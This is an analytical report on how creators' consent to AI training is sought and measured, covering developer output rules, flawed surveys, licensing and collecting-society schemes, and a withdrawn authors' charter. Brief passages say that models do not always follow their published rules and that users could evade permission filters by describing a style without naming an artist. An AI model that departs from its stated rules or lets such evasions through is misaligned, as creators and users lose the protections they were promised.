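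Anthropic (2023) said in a US policy filing that it had taken "significant steps" to make it harder for people to misuse Claude to produce outputs that infringe copyright. Like OpenAI's rule, these steps apply to the model's outputs, not its training.

### Styles, voices and songs

Some developers restrict imitation more than copyright law does. In March 2025, OpenAI said that ChatGPT's new image generator would refuse requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, but it still allowed the styles of studios. That month, users posted many pictures on social media that resembled frames from Studio Ghibli's films, even though the studio's best-known director, Hayao Miyazaki, was a living artist. The rule should give more protection to an illustrator who works alone under their own name than to one whose style the public knows by a studio's name. It also works only if the software recognises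 the name as an artist's, which is more likely for a famous painter than for a little-known illustrator.

Permission to use songs usually goes through a record label. The major labels sued the song generators Suno and Udio in 2024 and later began licensing music to them. Universal Music Group settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner Music Group settled with Suno a month later. Warner said that artists and songwriters would control whether their names, likenesses, voices and compositions appeared in new AI-generated music.

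A singer could use that promise to refuse a clone of their voice. It does not clearly let the singer keep existing recordings out of training, and the label may be able to license those recordings without asking. The complaints in the musicians' open letter of June 2026 suggest that their choice was limited in practice. Whether individual musicians can refuse depends on which use they object to, who owns the rights and what their contract allows.

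### What outsiders can check

Creators can test some of these promises themselves, but for others they have to take the company's word.

| Promise | What an outsider can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying robots.txt | Website logs, which show visits by crawlers that identify themselves | Crawlers using other names, and copies taken from other sites |
| Honouring an opt-out form | Whether the company confirms the request | Whether it left the work out of training |
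| Training only on licensed work | The company's description of its sources, or a certificate from an auditor | The full dataset and the contracts behind it |
| Refusing lyrics, characters or styles | The model's answers to test requests | Ways round the refusal that nobody has tried |
| Sharing revenue | The payment that arrives | The revenue and how the company divided it |

The promises about outputs are the easiest to test. A songwriters' group could ask a chatbot for the lyrics of 100 songs and count how often it printed them in full. Even if the chatbot refused every time, it might still fail on 3% of such requests, because a system with that failure rate would pass all 100 tests about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If users made a million such requests a day, the chatbot would print the full lyrics 30,000 times. The group would need more tests to rule out a 3% failure rate, and would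 have to repeat them whenever the company updated the model.

Both companies admit that their models don't always follow their rules. In October 2025, OpenAI warned that the models it had released "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. A year later, it gave the same warning about the new version, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude's outputs "might not always adhere to the constitution's ideals". Altman also expected some forbidden characters to get through Sora's filters. None of these warnings includes a failure rate, so a songwriter can't tell from them how often a chatbot prints protected lyrics.

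OpenAI began testing its models against the principles in its Model Spec around the time it published *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). A company's own tests are more useful to creators if it publishes the requests it used and reports the result for the rule on creators separately, because others can then repeat the tests.

A chatbot's answers are weak evidence of what it was trained on. It may have trained on a song's lyrics even if it refuses to print them, and if it does print them, it may have just found them on a website. Only the developer's training records could show whether the lyrics were used in training.

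### Why developers stop there

In its 2023 filing, Anthropic argued that copyright needs "appropriate limits" to support creativity and innovation. It believed that existing law and continued collaboration between everyone involved could reconcile their interests. Three years later, American courts still have not settled what existing law requires, and developers can keep training while creators wait.

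OpenAI limits its rules on outputs mainly to preserve users' freedom. It says it imposes rules that nobody can override only when it considers them necessary for the wide range of people who use its models. A broad ban on imitation would get in the way of a teacher who wants a pastiche for a lesson or a novelist who wants help with a parody. OpenAI also lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the aims of the Model Spec. Refusing to print lyrics serves that aim with little inconvenience to users. The refusal to imitate living artists probably has more to do with reputation than legal risk, since copyright does not generally require it.

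Restrictions on training are more expensive for developers. OpenAI told the British government that it feared having to remove data and retrain models repeatedly, a concern that applies to any rule that lets creators change their minds after a model is finished. A developer could avoid much of that expense by asking creators for permission before training, but it might then have less data than rivals that do not ask. Few companies are likely to accept that disadvantage unless their rivals do too.

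## How should creators be asked?

Much of the evidence about what creators want comes from organisations that collect fees for them or campaign on their behalf. These organisations know how to reach creators, and there would be far less evidence without them. But they usually send a survey link to their members and count whoever replies, and some of their questions are leading.

### Who answers

In January 2026 the Association of Photographers, a British professional body, published a survey in which 89.9% of respondents were not interested in licensing their images for machine learning. About 600 of its 3,000 members replied, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026), so roughly 539 people said they were not interested. The share among all members could be anywhere from 18%, if everyone who didn't reply would sell a licence, to 98%, if they would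 all refuse. Both extremes are unlikely, but the survey can't show where in that range the figure falls. The members are also a small part of the profession in Britain, which the association puts at about 50,000 people.

A bigger sample does not solve this problem. Suppose half of all illustrators would refuse a licence, and they are twice as likely as the others to answer a survey about AI. About two-thirds of the replies will come from those who would refuse, whether 100 people respond or 100,000. The 13,574 replies to the ALCS survey reduce the random error in its percentages, but not any bias from who chose to reply.

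Some organisations also accept answers from non-members. The Unsigned Guide, a music directory, advertised a two-minute survey by the Independent Society of Musicians that was open to "all musicians, composers and industry members". A record label's marketing manager could have answered it alongside the label's singers. Researchers can't calculate a response rate for an open link because they don't know how many people saw it.

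The results also depend on who counts as a creator. In YouTube's *AI & Creators*, 92% of creators were using generative AI tools, while 9% of ALCS members had knowingly used AI in their writing in 2024. Some of that gap reflects the different dates, but the surveys also sampled different groups. YouTube surveyed people in the online "creator economy", and many ALCS respondents were academics or over 65.

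Few of the surveys cover creators outside rich countries. Teosto, a Finnish music collecting society, compared its results with those from Germany and France in *AI in Finnish Music Industry 2025 SURVEY* (2025). A comparison with India or Nigeria would be more informative, because £250 is worth much more to an illustrator there and the local market for licences may be much smaller.

### How the question shapes the answer

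The Association of Illustrators' survey *AI and the Future of Illustration* mentions reduced fees, style imitation and unauthorised use of creative work before its first question. The association also tells respondents it will use the data for campaigning. It invites people whom AI has not affected to take part, but an illustrator who likes AI has little reason to spend ten minutes helping a campaign against it.

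A question can also assume the fact it asks about. For *Generative AI needs an ethical reboot*, the Copyright Licensing Agency, a British licensing body, asked creators and rightsholders whether they knew that developers were training models on their work without consent. All of the publishers said they did. A publisher who doubted that this had happened could only answer "no", which sounds like being uninformed. The Australian Society of Authors described its survey as a study of how "the theft of their work" had affected writers and illustrators. If its questions used the same language, anyone who didn't consider training theft would have found them hard to answer.

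A neutrally worded question can still leave out an answer that people want to give. ALCS asked members whether they would prefer ALCS or their publisher to manage any AI licensing. About 81% chose ALCS and 4% chose their publisher. The only other option was "not sure", so writers who wanted no licensing, or wanted to handle it themselves, could not say so. In the same survey, 2,324 people rejected a training licence but only 1,974 ticked "not sure" on this question, so at least 350 of those who rejected the licence still chose ALCS or their publisher to manage licensing.

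The photographers' survey named no price, so a photographer who was "not interested" in licensing may have imagined a fee of £5 and might reconsider at £5,000. Of the same respondents, 98.4% wanted compensation for past use, so at least 88% wanted compensation but had no interest in selling a licence. They may see damages and permission as different in principle, or they may have been reacting to the low fees they expected. *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI* (2025) addressed this by asking 419 authors and illustrators whether they consented to training, separately for existing and future works, and what minimum payment they would require. Even so, respondents could name a high figure without risking a sale, because nobody was offering to buy.

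Survey respondents can also agree that creators deserve more control without giving anything up. More than nine in ten respondents told PRS for Music, a British collecting society, that they wanted to decide whether developers could train on their music. Muse Group, which makes music software, found that only 41% of musicians rejected training on others' work without permission. PRS asked musicians about their own songs, while Muse Group asked about other people's, and each organisation surveyed its own audience. Either figure alone would misrepresent what musicians in general want.

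### Tracing the 99%

In January 2026 the Society of Authors, the Association of Illustrators, the Association of Photographers, the Independent Society of Musicians and the actors' union Equity published *Brave New World? Justice for Creators in the Age of Gen AI*. This report is separate from the ALCS report, which has a similar title. The five organisations call for laws on consent, licensing, transparency and payment. Creative Boom says their evidence came from more than 10,000 creators. According to Wiggin, 99% of the creators surveyed said that developers had scraped their work without consent.

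That is hard to reconcile with the ALCS survey, in which 77% of respondents did not know whether anyone had trained a model on their work and only 8% said someone had. The result of a survey of British novelists the following year fell in between. The Bookseller's *Published novelists believe AI will entirely replace authors’ work* reports that almost 60% said their work had been used without permission or payment.

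The report combines responses from 10,000 creators to different surveys, which the five organisations ran between 2023 and 2025, according to The Stage's *On the brink arts leaders ramp up warnings over AI use*. Some of the data was two years old when the press reported it. According to Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Creative Industries Call for an AI Regulatory Framework*, 43% of literary translators had earned less because of AI, and 36% reported cancelled or redirected commissions. Both figures match those from a January 2024 survey described in the Society of Authors' *SoA survey reveals a third of translators and quarter of illustrators*. The society, which has 12,500 members, received 787 responses from members and other authors.

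Neither Wiggin nor Creative Boom gives the question that produced the 99% figure or says which organisation asked it. That figure would describe all 10,000 creators only if all five organisations had asked much the same question.

The ALCS data show how leaving out respondents can raise such a figure. Among all respondents, 8% said that models had trained on their work. Excluding everyone who answered "don't know" raises this to 33% (1,046 of 3,126). ALCS then asked those 1,046 people whether they or their publisher had given permission, and 92% of those who knew said no. A survey that put the consent question only to people who already believed developers had used their work could therefore get close to 99%, even if most creators did not know whether their work had been used. It is unclear whether *Brave New World?* restricted the question in this way, so policymakers should not use the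 99% as an estimate of how many creators have had their work used without permission.

The claim also became firmer as people repeated it. IFOW wrote that most creatives "believe" developers scraped their work. Wiggin wrote that they "say" this happened, and The Independent's *Urgent warning over GenAI causing a ‘creative jobs crisis’* reported that 99% "have had" their work scraped. Many creators may be right, but a survey can show only what they believe.

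The press release for the Association of Photographers' *Brave New World?* (2026) also misreported a number. It said photographers' income was "down by 142%", although income can't fall by more than 100%. The average reported loss to AI had risen by 142%, from £14,400 a year earlier, according to PoliticsHome, to £34,900 in the new survey. Respondents' income had gone up by 10%, as PetaPixel reports. PetaPixel also gives the total loss as £1,012 million, or $1.4 million, which must mean £1.012 million. Dividing this by £34,900 gives 29, so the average seems to come from 29 photographers, about one in 20 of those who replied.

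### Who speaks for creators

Politicians hear from organisations more often than from individual creators. In *AI and copyright* (2025), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee took its first evidence from the chief executives of the Association of Photographers, the Society of Authors, UK Music and the News Media Association. UK Music represents the whole music industry, including labels, and the News Media Association represents publishers. A committee can't question 50,000 photographers, so it has to rely on representatives. But a chief executive will usually present the position most members share, and may not mention a photographer who would license their work to an AI developer for £500.

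*When Algorithms Meet Artists* tests whether the wider public debate covers what artists care about. Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein searched Google for phrases about AI and art and collected 125 English-language documents from the first page of results, including news articles, podcasts, legal filings and research papers from 2013 to 2025. They split the documents into 1,736 passages and used a language model to turn each passage into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings had similar numbers. Software then grouped the passages into 20 topics.

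Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein added artists' views to their analysis by taking the answers of 252 US artists from the survey by Lovato and colleagues and rewriting them as 1,259 short sentences, such as "I agree that AI art models are a threat to art workers". Almost 95% of these sentences fell under two topics, one about authenticity and human creativity and the other about AI as a creative collaborator. Fifteen topics, which held 58% of the passages, contained none of the artists' sentences, including topics on copyright and on tools that defend artists against AI. Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein conclude that parts of the public debate are about artists but don't include them.

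Survey answers are much shorter than news articles, so the researchers repeated the comparison with 750 short sentences from the public documents. The gap hardly changed, going from 0.740 to 0.734 on a scale where 0 means both sets are spread across the topics in the same way and 1 means they are completely separate.

Sentence length therefore explains little of the result, but the templates may explain more. The researchers built all 252 sentences about ownership from fixed phrases, so it is not surprising that they all landed in the same topic. The researchers also checked 38 answers that artists had written in their own words, and 84% landed in the same area as the matching template sentences. This is reassuring, but the test was small.

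The empty topics are a more serious difficulty. Lovato and colleagues asked artists about threat, usefulness, ownership, payment and disclosure, so the answers were unlikely to fall under topics about museum exhibitions or the history of image generators. Artists may also be speaking in a topic that is counted as empty. One of the 15 empty topics, with 165 passages, is labeled "Artist Reflections on Technology". In addition, the artists' answers all date from 2023, and the search excluded social media.

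The survey answers give a simpler reason to ask artists directly. Only 104 of the 252 artists took one of the two sides that news coverage tends to present, AI as a threat or AI as a tool. Another 55 thought it was both a threat to art workers and a positive development. Of the artists who had used AI art models, 30% held this mixed view, compared with 11% of those who had not. A consultation that asks people whether they are for or against AI would misrepresent most of these artists.

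Large consultations are also hard to summarise. The US Copyright Office received roughly 10,000 comments after it asked the public about copyright and AI in 2023. Counting the comments for and against training would give a film studio and a hobbyist the same weight, and template letters would complicate the count, as they did in the British results. An analyst could group near-identical letters, separate creators from companies and trade bodies, and record the conditions under which each writer would allow training. Reading 600 comments chosen at random would be enough to estimate how common each position was among the 10,000 to within about four percentage points, though the estimate would describe only people who write to the Copyright Office.

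### Better ways to ask

The first improvement is to choose people at random instead of waiting for volunteers. Collecting societies have long lists of creators to draw from. The University of Glasgow's *Future of UK's writing profession is under threat* (2022) describes a survey of 60,000 British authors about their earnings. The collecting society ALCS commissioned it, but the university's research centre CREATe carried it out independently. The same arrangement would work for a survey about AI. Researchers would draw names at random within each profession, pay people for their time and send several reminders. If everyone replied, a sample of 600 would give a result within four percentage points of the true figure 95% of the time (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 600) = 0.04). Not everyone will reply, so researchers should also offer more money to a random few of those who don't, to find out how their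 views differ.

Society membership lists and registers of works leave some creators out. A fan artist may belong to no society, and an animator who signed over all rights may have nothing to register. Researchers could find some of them by sampling public portfolios and freelancing sites.

Survey respondents tend to say yes to everything, and questions that force a trade-off prevent this. The guidebook experiment on credit worked this way, and researchers could similarly ask creators to choose between two AI licences that differ in fee, length, credit and limits on imitation. If each extra £100 made illustrators four percentage points more likely to choose a licence, and a ban on imitating them by name made them 20 points more likely, the ban would be worth about £500 to them. Participants should also be able to reject both licences, an option the guidebook experiment did not offer.

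Real offers provide better evidence because the answer determines whether a sale happens. In the simplest version, researchers offer different people different prices at random and count how many accept each. To find each person's minimum, researchers can ask an illustrator, for example, to write down the lowest fee they would take, and then draw a price at random. If the price is at least as high as the illustrator's figure, the sale goes ahead at the drawn price; otherwise, there is no sale.

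An illustrator who would accept no less than £300 has no reason to write any other figure. If they write £500 and the price drawn is £400, they lose a sale they wanted. If they write £100 and the price drawn is £200, they have to sell for less than the licence is worth to them. But the rules take some explaining, so fixed prices are safer in a large study.

Finally, panels can show what creators think once they know more. Researchers survey a random group, give them a briefing that both developers and creators' organisations have checked, and let them question experts and discuss the subject in small groups. They then ask the group the same questions again. A second group answers twice without discussion, so researchers can allow for changes caused by the news. The Institute for the Future of Work and its university partners have already combined workshops with surveys, reaching 335 people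 in 2024 with the help of four British unions. A random sample would add creators who are not in a union.

### A study that Britain could run

An independent university team could combine these methods, using lists from ALCS for writers, DACS for visual artists and PRS for Music for songwriters and composers. It would draw 2,000 names from each list and pay £20 to everyone who finished. Suppose 2,400 of the 6,000 take part and own rights they could license.

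| Step | Who takes part | What happens | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | All 2,400 | They answer questions on training, payment, credit and imitation | Stated preferences |
| Discussion | 400 of them, chosen at random | They spend two evenings with a briefing and experts | Nothing yet |
| Second survey | All 2,400 | They answer the same questions again | Whether discussion changes minds |
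| Real offer | All 2,400 | They accept or refuse a licence at a random price | Revealed preferences |
| Follow-up | 300 of the 3,600 who did not take part | They get £100 for answering three questions | How non-participants differ |

A named developer that had agreed to buy would offer participants a price for a three-year licence to train on one book, 20 pictures or ten songs. The price would be £50, £250, £1,000 or £2,500, with a quarter of participants offered each. The highest is somewhat more than the $2,500 a book that HarperCollins offered its authors. Half of the contracts at each price would also require the developer to block requests that name the creator. Participants would need a clear warning that a developer can't remove their work's influence when the licence ends.

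The main result would be the share who accept at each price. If acceptance rises from 20% at £50 to 60% at £2,500, money matters a great deal, and at most 40% would refuse on any terms. If it stays near 20% at every price, higher fees within that range would not persuade the rest. The team could also see how many people who ruled out licensing in the survey later accepted a real offer, which no existing survey of creators' attitudes can show. To test the effect of discussion, the team should compare everyone invited to the evenings with everyone not invited, because those who turn up will be the keenest.

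With 600 people at each price, the team could detect a difference of about six points between two prices. Within one profession, the difference would have to be about ten points to be detected, since only 200 writers would see each price. The study could therefore compare writers with illustrators, but not poets with romance novelists.

If everyone accepted, the licences would cost £2.28 million. The team could cut this to about £228,000 by telling participants in advance that it would carry out one in ten of the accepted offers, chosen at random. Participants would still have a reason to decide carefully, because any accepted offer might be carried out. Payments for taking part would add up to £78,000, before staff costs. Researchers repeating the study in a poorer country should set the prices as a share of local earnings instead of converting them from pounds.

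### What a good survey cannot settle

The price creators will accept depends on the law. An illustrator who expects courts to let developers train for free may take £50, because the alternative is nothing. The same illustrator might hold out for £1,000 if developers clearly needed permission. A study of the prices creators accept under today's rules therefore can't show which rules would be fair.

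A study of 2,400 people also cannot reproduce what happens when a whole profession licenses its work. One illustrator who licenses 20 pictures for £250 hardly changes what a model can do. If 100,000 illustrators accept, they may all lose commissions to the resulting model, and so may those who refused. Each person could be right to accept the offer and still be worse off because so many others accepted too. Researchers can ask creators whether they would prefer to decide collectively, but they can't expose participants to the consequences of that decision.

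Surveys of creators also leave out other people with a stake, such as readers, teachers who use AI and students who hope to become illustrators. Even a perfect survey of creators would not show how much weight to give these other interests.

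## How should conflicting preferences become rules?

Suppose one rule for AI training had to cover all 13,574 writers in the ALCS survey, and each had written one book. In the survey, 6,497 writers (48%) said they would support a training licence, 2,324 (17%) said they would not, and 4,753 (35%) were unsure. Five reasonable-sounding rules would treat their books very differently.

| Rule | Books a developer could use | Writers who said no | Writers who were unsure |
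|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of those who gave a definite answer | 13,574 (100%) | Included anyway | Included |
| Majority of everyone asked | None | Left out | Left out |
| Opt-in | 6,497 (48%) | Left out | Left out unless they sign |
| Opt-out | Up to 11,250 (83%) | Left out if they object | Included unless they object |
| Unanimity | None | Left out | Left out |

Of the writers who gave a definite answer, 74% (6,497 of 8,821) said yes to the licence, but they make up just under half of all respondents. If a majority vote bound every writer, developers would get every book or none, depending on whether the unsure writers were counted. Under an opt-in or an opt-out, the writers who said yes and those who said no can both get what they want. The two rules differ only in how they treat the unsure writers, whose books are left out by default under an opt-in and included by default under an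 opt-out.

The table assumes that everyone who has a preference acts on it. If only half of them fill in a form, an opt-in rule admits about 24% of the books and an opt-out rule about 91%, so the gap between the two nearly doubles. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025), Ed Newton-Rex of Fairly Trained described an opt-out scheme he had run at an AI company. Fewer than 10% of the people who could opt out did so, and he thought the others had missed the email or were unsure what it meant. He campaigns against opt-outs and did not say how many people had wanted to opt out.

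These figures illustrate the rules and do not predict what writers would do. Another survey answer is a reason not to use a simple majority vote. Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reports that 72% of the same writers preferred to keep a right to opt out, which a vote to license every book would have taken away.

### What a vote can decide

Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, gives another reason to be careful with votes. Imagine 300 writers choosing between an opt-in, a paid licence with an opt-out, and a statutory licence:

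- 100 care most about control. They rank the opt-in first, the paid opt-out second and the statutory licence last.
- 100 want money without paperwork, but with a way out. They rank the paid opt-out first, the statutory licence second and the opt-in last.
- 100 expect most writers to miss any notice. They rank the statutory licence first because it pays everyone, the opt-in second and the paid opt-out last.

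The opt-in beats the paid opt-out by 200 votes to 100, the paid opt-out beats the statutory licence by the same margin, and the statutory licence beats the opt-in. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the winner. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options avoids every problem of this kind, unless it lets one person decide. ALCS asked about each scheme separately, so its survey can't show whether British writers' preferences are circular in this way.

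A group needs a vote only when one answer has to apply to everyone. A collecting society can have only one formula for dividing its fund, but one novelist can license a book while another refuses.

Leaving the decision to each person can make everyone worse off when their choices affect other people. Amartya Sen, another economist, showed in 1970 that protecting even a small area of personal choice can conflict with an outcome that everyone prefers. Suppose a developer offers 100,000 illustrators £250 each, and every acceptance improves the model enough to cost each illustrator 1p in lost commissions. Anyone who accepts is £249.99 better off than if they had refused. But if all of them accept, each loses £1,000 in commissions and ends up £750 worse off. The illustrators could avoid this, and each still be free to refuse, by voting for a minimum fee of more than £1,000 or for limits on what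 the model may produce.

| Question | Who could decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| May a developer train on this drawing? | Its owner | The answer can differ from one drawing to the next |
| May a model sing in this voice? | The singer | The voice identifies one person |
| What is the lowest fee a society will accept? | Its members, by vote | One cheap deal weakens everyone's position |
| How does a society divide its fund? | Its members, with safeguards for small groups | Novelists could outvote poets and take their share |
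| Must developers disclose their training data? | Parliament | The rule also affects people who are not creators |

### Asking every owner

Individual permission is the only method that never includes a work against its owner's wishes, but it is slow unless one owner holds many works. For example, Newton-Rex told the Communications and Digital Committee that Stability AI had licensed 800,000 songs in one deal with an audio company, in return for a share of revenue.

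Asking creators for permission costs less when they are already signing other paperwork. *The Third Option* (2026) proposes that academic journals offer authors an optional AI training agreement after accepting their article, so that they can refuse without risking rejection. The proposal does little for older articles, because contacting their authors is expensive and many may not reply.

Setting a rule is harder when a work has several owners. Suppose three people wrote a script together and each has a 48% chance of agreeing to a licence, independently of the others. If all three must agree, a developer can license 11% of such scripts (0.48³). If two are enough, it can license 47%, and if one is enough, 86%. People who work together probably think alike, which would bring these figures closer together. British law generally requires every joint owner to agree, whereas in the United States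 one joint owner can usually grant a non-exclusive licence alone and share the proceeds.

Sometimes each contributor can decide about their own part. If a lyricist refuses and the composer agrees, a developer could use the melody without the words. The planned British collective licence works a little like this. It covers only text, so a developer could license the words of a picture book without its illustrations. Reema Selhi of DACS, the visual artists' society, told the Communications and Digital Committee that DACS had not joined because it could not tell where developers had found the images they used.

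A recording of a song can't be divided so easily, because it contains both the singer's voice and the lyricist's words. Requiring every contributor to agree protects the person who objects most and suits decisions that are hard to reverse. But it also lets one contributor hold out for most of the fee. A compromise would let a majority license the recording for training while each performer kept a veto over imitation of their own voice.

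Some works have no owner to ask for permission. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) points out that communities may regard folk songs and songs of political struggle as something they look after together rather than anyone's property. No individual singer can give permission for the community, and a copyright register will not list such songs.

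### Permission by type of use

Many of the undecided writers might have a definite answer to a more precise question. When Creative Commons (2023) consulted people who share their work openly, their wishes depended on whether a researcher, a non-profit or a company was using the AI, and on what it was used for. They viewed editing a new picture, producing pictures that compete with the originals, and imitating a particular artist differently, especially if someone then posed as that artist for money.

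Creative Commons considered preference signals, which are machine-readable requests attached to a work. Unlike most opt-out tools, they can express permission as well as refusal. But the licence would not make the requests enforceable, and Creative Commons had not settled whether the rightsholder or the original artist should set them. For example, an illustrator who sold the lighthouse picture might want to forbid imitation while the publisher wanted to allow it.

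Hutiri and colleagues, who work at Sony AI, propose checking permission each time someone uses a model. One piece of software picks out the songs and people mentioned in a user's request. Another looks them up in a register where rightsholders have stated their conditions. If the conditions are met, the system generates the output, logs it and credits the rightsholder, who can then be paid. Users may not refer to works outside the register, and rightsholders can change or withdraw their consent.

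Their example is a request for "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of Grimes, a musician who has invited people to use an AI version of her voice. In the example, Grimes lets users combine her voice with their own songs but not with other people's, a condition that a single yes or no could not express. The system refuses the request and suggests one she would allow. It would have refused even without her condition, because "Rolling in the Deep" is not in the register.

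Nobody has yet shown that such a system can check requests accurately. Users could evade it by describing a style without naming the artist. Withdrawing consent would not remove a work's influence from a trained model. Hutiri and colleagues also expect famous artists to gain most, because users ask for them by name. They accept that many creators oppose AI however detailed the form is. Sony owns a large music business, so it has a commercial interest in a system that charges for such requests.

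Detailed forms also bring back the problem of defaults. Three stages (training, generating and publishing), four kinds of use and three kinds of user make 36 combinations. Few illustrators will tick 36 boxes for each of 200 drawings, so most will accept the defaults. A short list of ready-made choices, such as "research only" or "anything except imitating me", would be easier to use, but whoever wrote it would have a lot of influence over the result.

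### Collecting societies with a mandate

A collecting society can ask rightsholders for permission once and then deal with many developers. The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) planned to launch a British licence in the third quarter of 2025, according to *CLA announces development of Generative AI Training Licence*, mainly to help publishers and authors who could not negotiate their own deals. It missed that date, and in December 2025 its general counsel, Serena Dederding, told the Communications and Digital Committee that the licence would come in 2026.

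Wiggin's *AI and Publishing* explains that publishers choose whether to join the scheme, which works to include and what developers may do with them. A publisher could let a chatbot retrieve its books when answering questions but refuse to let anyone train on them. The scheme combines collective licensing with permission by type of use, and it avoids the 36 boxes by offering three purposes: training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and retrieval.

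The Copyright Licensing Agency's *AI Solution* page directs authors to ALCS and publishers to their own licensing body, but creators also need to know what happens when a publisher opts in and the author objects. If the publisher's consent is enough, the scheme lets companies opt in but may give a novelist no choice.

A survey is also a weak mandate. ALCS represents about 130,000 authors, so the 6,497 who supported a training licence are about 5% of them. The other 95% include many who would have said yes, but ALCS can't tell which ones. An individual opt-in solves this for the members who sign, but leaves a smaller catalogue to license. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026) warns that small, independent creators are the least likely to hear about a voluntary scheme or have time to join, although AI threatens them most. It also questions whether societies have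 much bargaining power against companies that can go straight to large content suppliers.

Collecting societies can set defaults too. In Australia, the extension to Copyright Agency's Annual Business Licence lets a business's staff put members' works into AI prompts unless the members exclude them, according to the agency's *Managing participation in Annual Business Licence extension*. In July 2026, Publishers' Licensing Services, one of the CLA's owners, asked British publishers whether to include them by default in a similar permission for schools and universities, according to ALPSP's *PLS consultation on workplace generative AI permissions* (2026). Neither permission covers training. A default is easier to defend for a teacher summarising a chapter than for a developer building a competing product, because the teacher's use is small and ends with the lesson.

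France may try to get its collecting societies to bargain on common terms. The commission that supervises them published ten recommendations in its annual report on 2 December 2026 (Satellifacts, *Cour des comptes*, 2026). It advised seven societies of authors and performers, including the music society SACEM, to agree together on the principles of their first AI licences (Loupia, *Les géants de l'IA paieront-ils les auteurs pour leurs œuvres ?*, 2026).

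Common principles would stop a developer from getting cheap terms from one society and using them as a benchmark for the others. They could also set standards that no society could win alone, such as regular reports on which works a developer used. But seven boards might agree on terms that their members have never discussed. The societies could reduce this risk by putting the principles to their general assemblies before signing anything. Procirep, a French society for film and television producers, extended its mandate to generative AI in 2026, as Dréant (2026) reported in *Procirep/Angoa* after the society's general assembly in June. That mandate covers producers' rights, so it doesn't authorize Procirep to speak for actors or screenwriters.

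### Licensing people who never joined

An extended collective licence also covers creators who have not joined the society that issues it. *Pro-Copyright, Pro-AI* (Huss-Ekerhult and Baris, 2025) traces the system to the Nordic countries and sets out its usual conditions. The society must already represent a substantial number of the creators whose works the licence covers, and it must pay members and non-members on an equal basis. In most cases, non-members can forbid the use of their work. Huss-Ekerhult and Baris work for IFRRO, whose member societies would gain from more licensing.

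For the writers in the ALCS example, this would be an opt-out with payment. Developers could use up to 83% of the books, and the unsure writers would at least earn something. But "a substantial number" is vague. If it meant half of all writers, the 48% would not be enough, and if it meant a third, they could commit everyone who didn't object. Huss-Ekerhult and Baris think the system works best in countries where rightsholders are well organised, but illustrators who post their work online generally are not. The missed emails in Newton-Rex's scheme would also be a problem here.

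A safer version would require the society to contact every non-member it can find, accept objections in one step, and hold unclaimed money for several years. It could also exclude unpublished work and anything an illustrator has posted with a request not to train on it.

Some compulsory systems also allow refusal, though not by individual creators. Under mandatory collective management, creators can exercise a right only through a collecting society. Wolters Kluwer notes that the society can still refuse to license a developer, whereas nobody can refuse under a statutory licence. A society might refuse to license a company that keeps no records. But this power does little for a writer who objects to all AI training when the society's board wants to sell licences.

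### Union bargaining

Unions can change the terms on offer as well as choose between them, because their members can refuse to work. Individual illustrators offered £250 don't have that power. The drawback is that a majority vote binds every member. SAG-AFTRA's members approved the agreement that ended their 2023 strike with 78% of the vote, on a turnout of about 38%. So roughly 30% of eligible members voted for replica rules that now apply to all of them, including actors who wanted a ban.

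A rule that binds everyone is easier to justify for working conditions than for existing works. All the actors on a film need the same minimum terms, or the producer will hire whoever asks for least. A novelist, by contrast, can keep old books out of a deal without undermining it. A union agreement can also set a minimum and leave the final decision to the member, as SAG-AFTRA's does by requiring an actor's consent to a replica.

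Many creators can't use this method. Most illustrators and novelists are self-employed, and competition law in many countries limits how far self-employed people can agree on prices, because it treats them as separate businesses. They also have no common employer to strike against. If every British illustrator stopped work, a developer could still train on the pictures it already had.

### A charter that members had not seen

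An organisation can have a clear mandate on one question but not on another. On 14 October 2026, the Society of Authors and other bodies launched a charter on the use of generative AI. *Creative industries launch Ethical AI Charter* (Davis, 2026) called it a small step towards defining responsible AI. Publishers, agents, producers and prize bodies could sign it to pledge responsible use of the technology. The Society of Authors' *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries* (2026) acknowledges the use of creative work without permission, the threat to creators' jobs and the environmental costs.

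The society's chief executive, Anna Ganley, said the groups had acted "in the vacuum of any meaningful policy from governments" (quoted in Albanese, 2026, *Authors, Industry Groups Announce Global ‘Charter’ for the ‘Ethical’ Use*). The day after the launch, she defended the idea of common standards for the publishing industry (Ganley, 2026, *CEO Blog*). There is a case for such standards, since publishers were going to use AI whether or not authors approved, and a pledge might restrain them.

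The Society of Authors withdrew from the Ethical AI Charter on 21 October, a week after the launch, so that it could listen to members. Members had objected that nobody consulted them, according to *Society of Authors quits ethical AI charter it launched* (2026), a report by Entangled Text, which sells AI writing software. The Bookseller's *Society of Authors withdraws from Ethical AI Charter after member backlash* (2026) confirms the backlash. *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries* (Davis, 2026) announced a discussion at the annual general meeting on 19 November.

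The Society of Authors' short online *AI Charter feedback form* (2026) asks members whether there is any value, in principle, in a charter "which encourages accountability around AI use in the publishing industry". They can answer yes, no or undecided. The form then asks what changes they would want "if so", and suggests removing the word "ethical" from the title or replacing the word "promote". A last box takes other comments.

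Accountability is hard to oppose, and a member could say yes to it while thinking the society should have nothing to do with this charter. The form has no question about whether the society should rejoin, or about whether publishers should use generative AI at all, the issue on which a word like "ethical" is most likely to divide members. A better form would have gone to members before the launch and offered three choices: rejoin, rejoin only if the charter changes, or stay out.

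The society had told developers for years to ask first, and its members evidently expected the same from their own organisation. Its quick withdrawal is to its credit. Members who pay a subscription and can vote at a general meeting have power over their leaders that illustrators don't have over AI companies.

### Panels and public input

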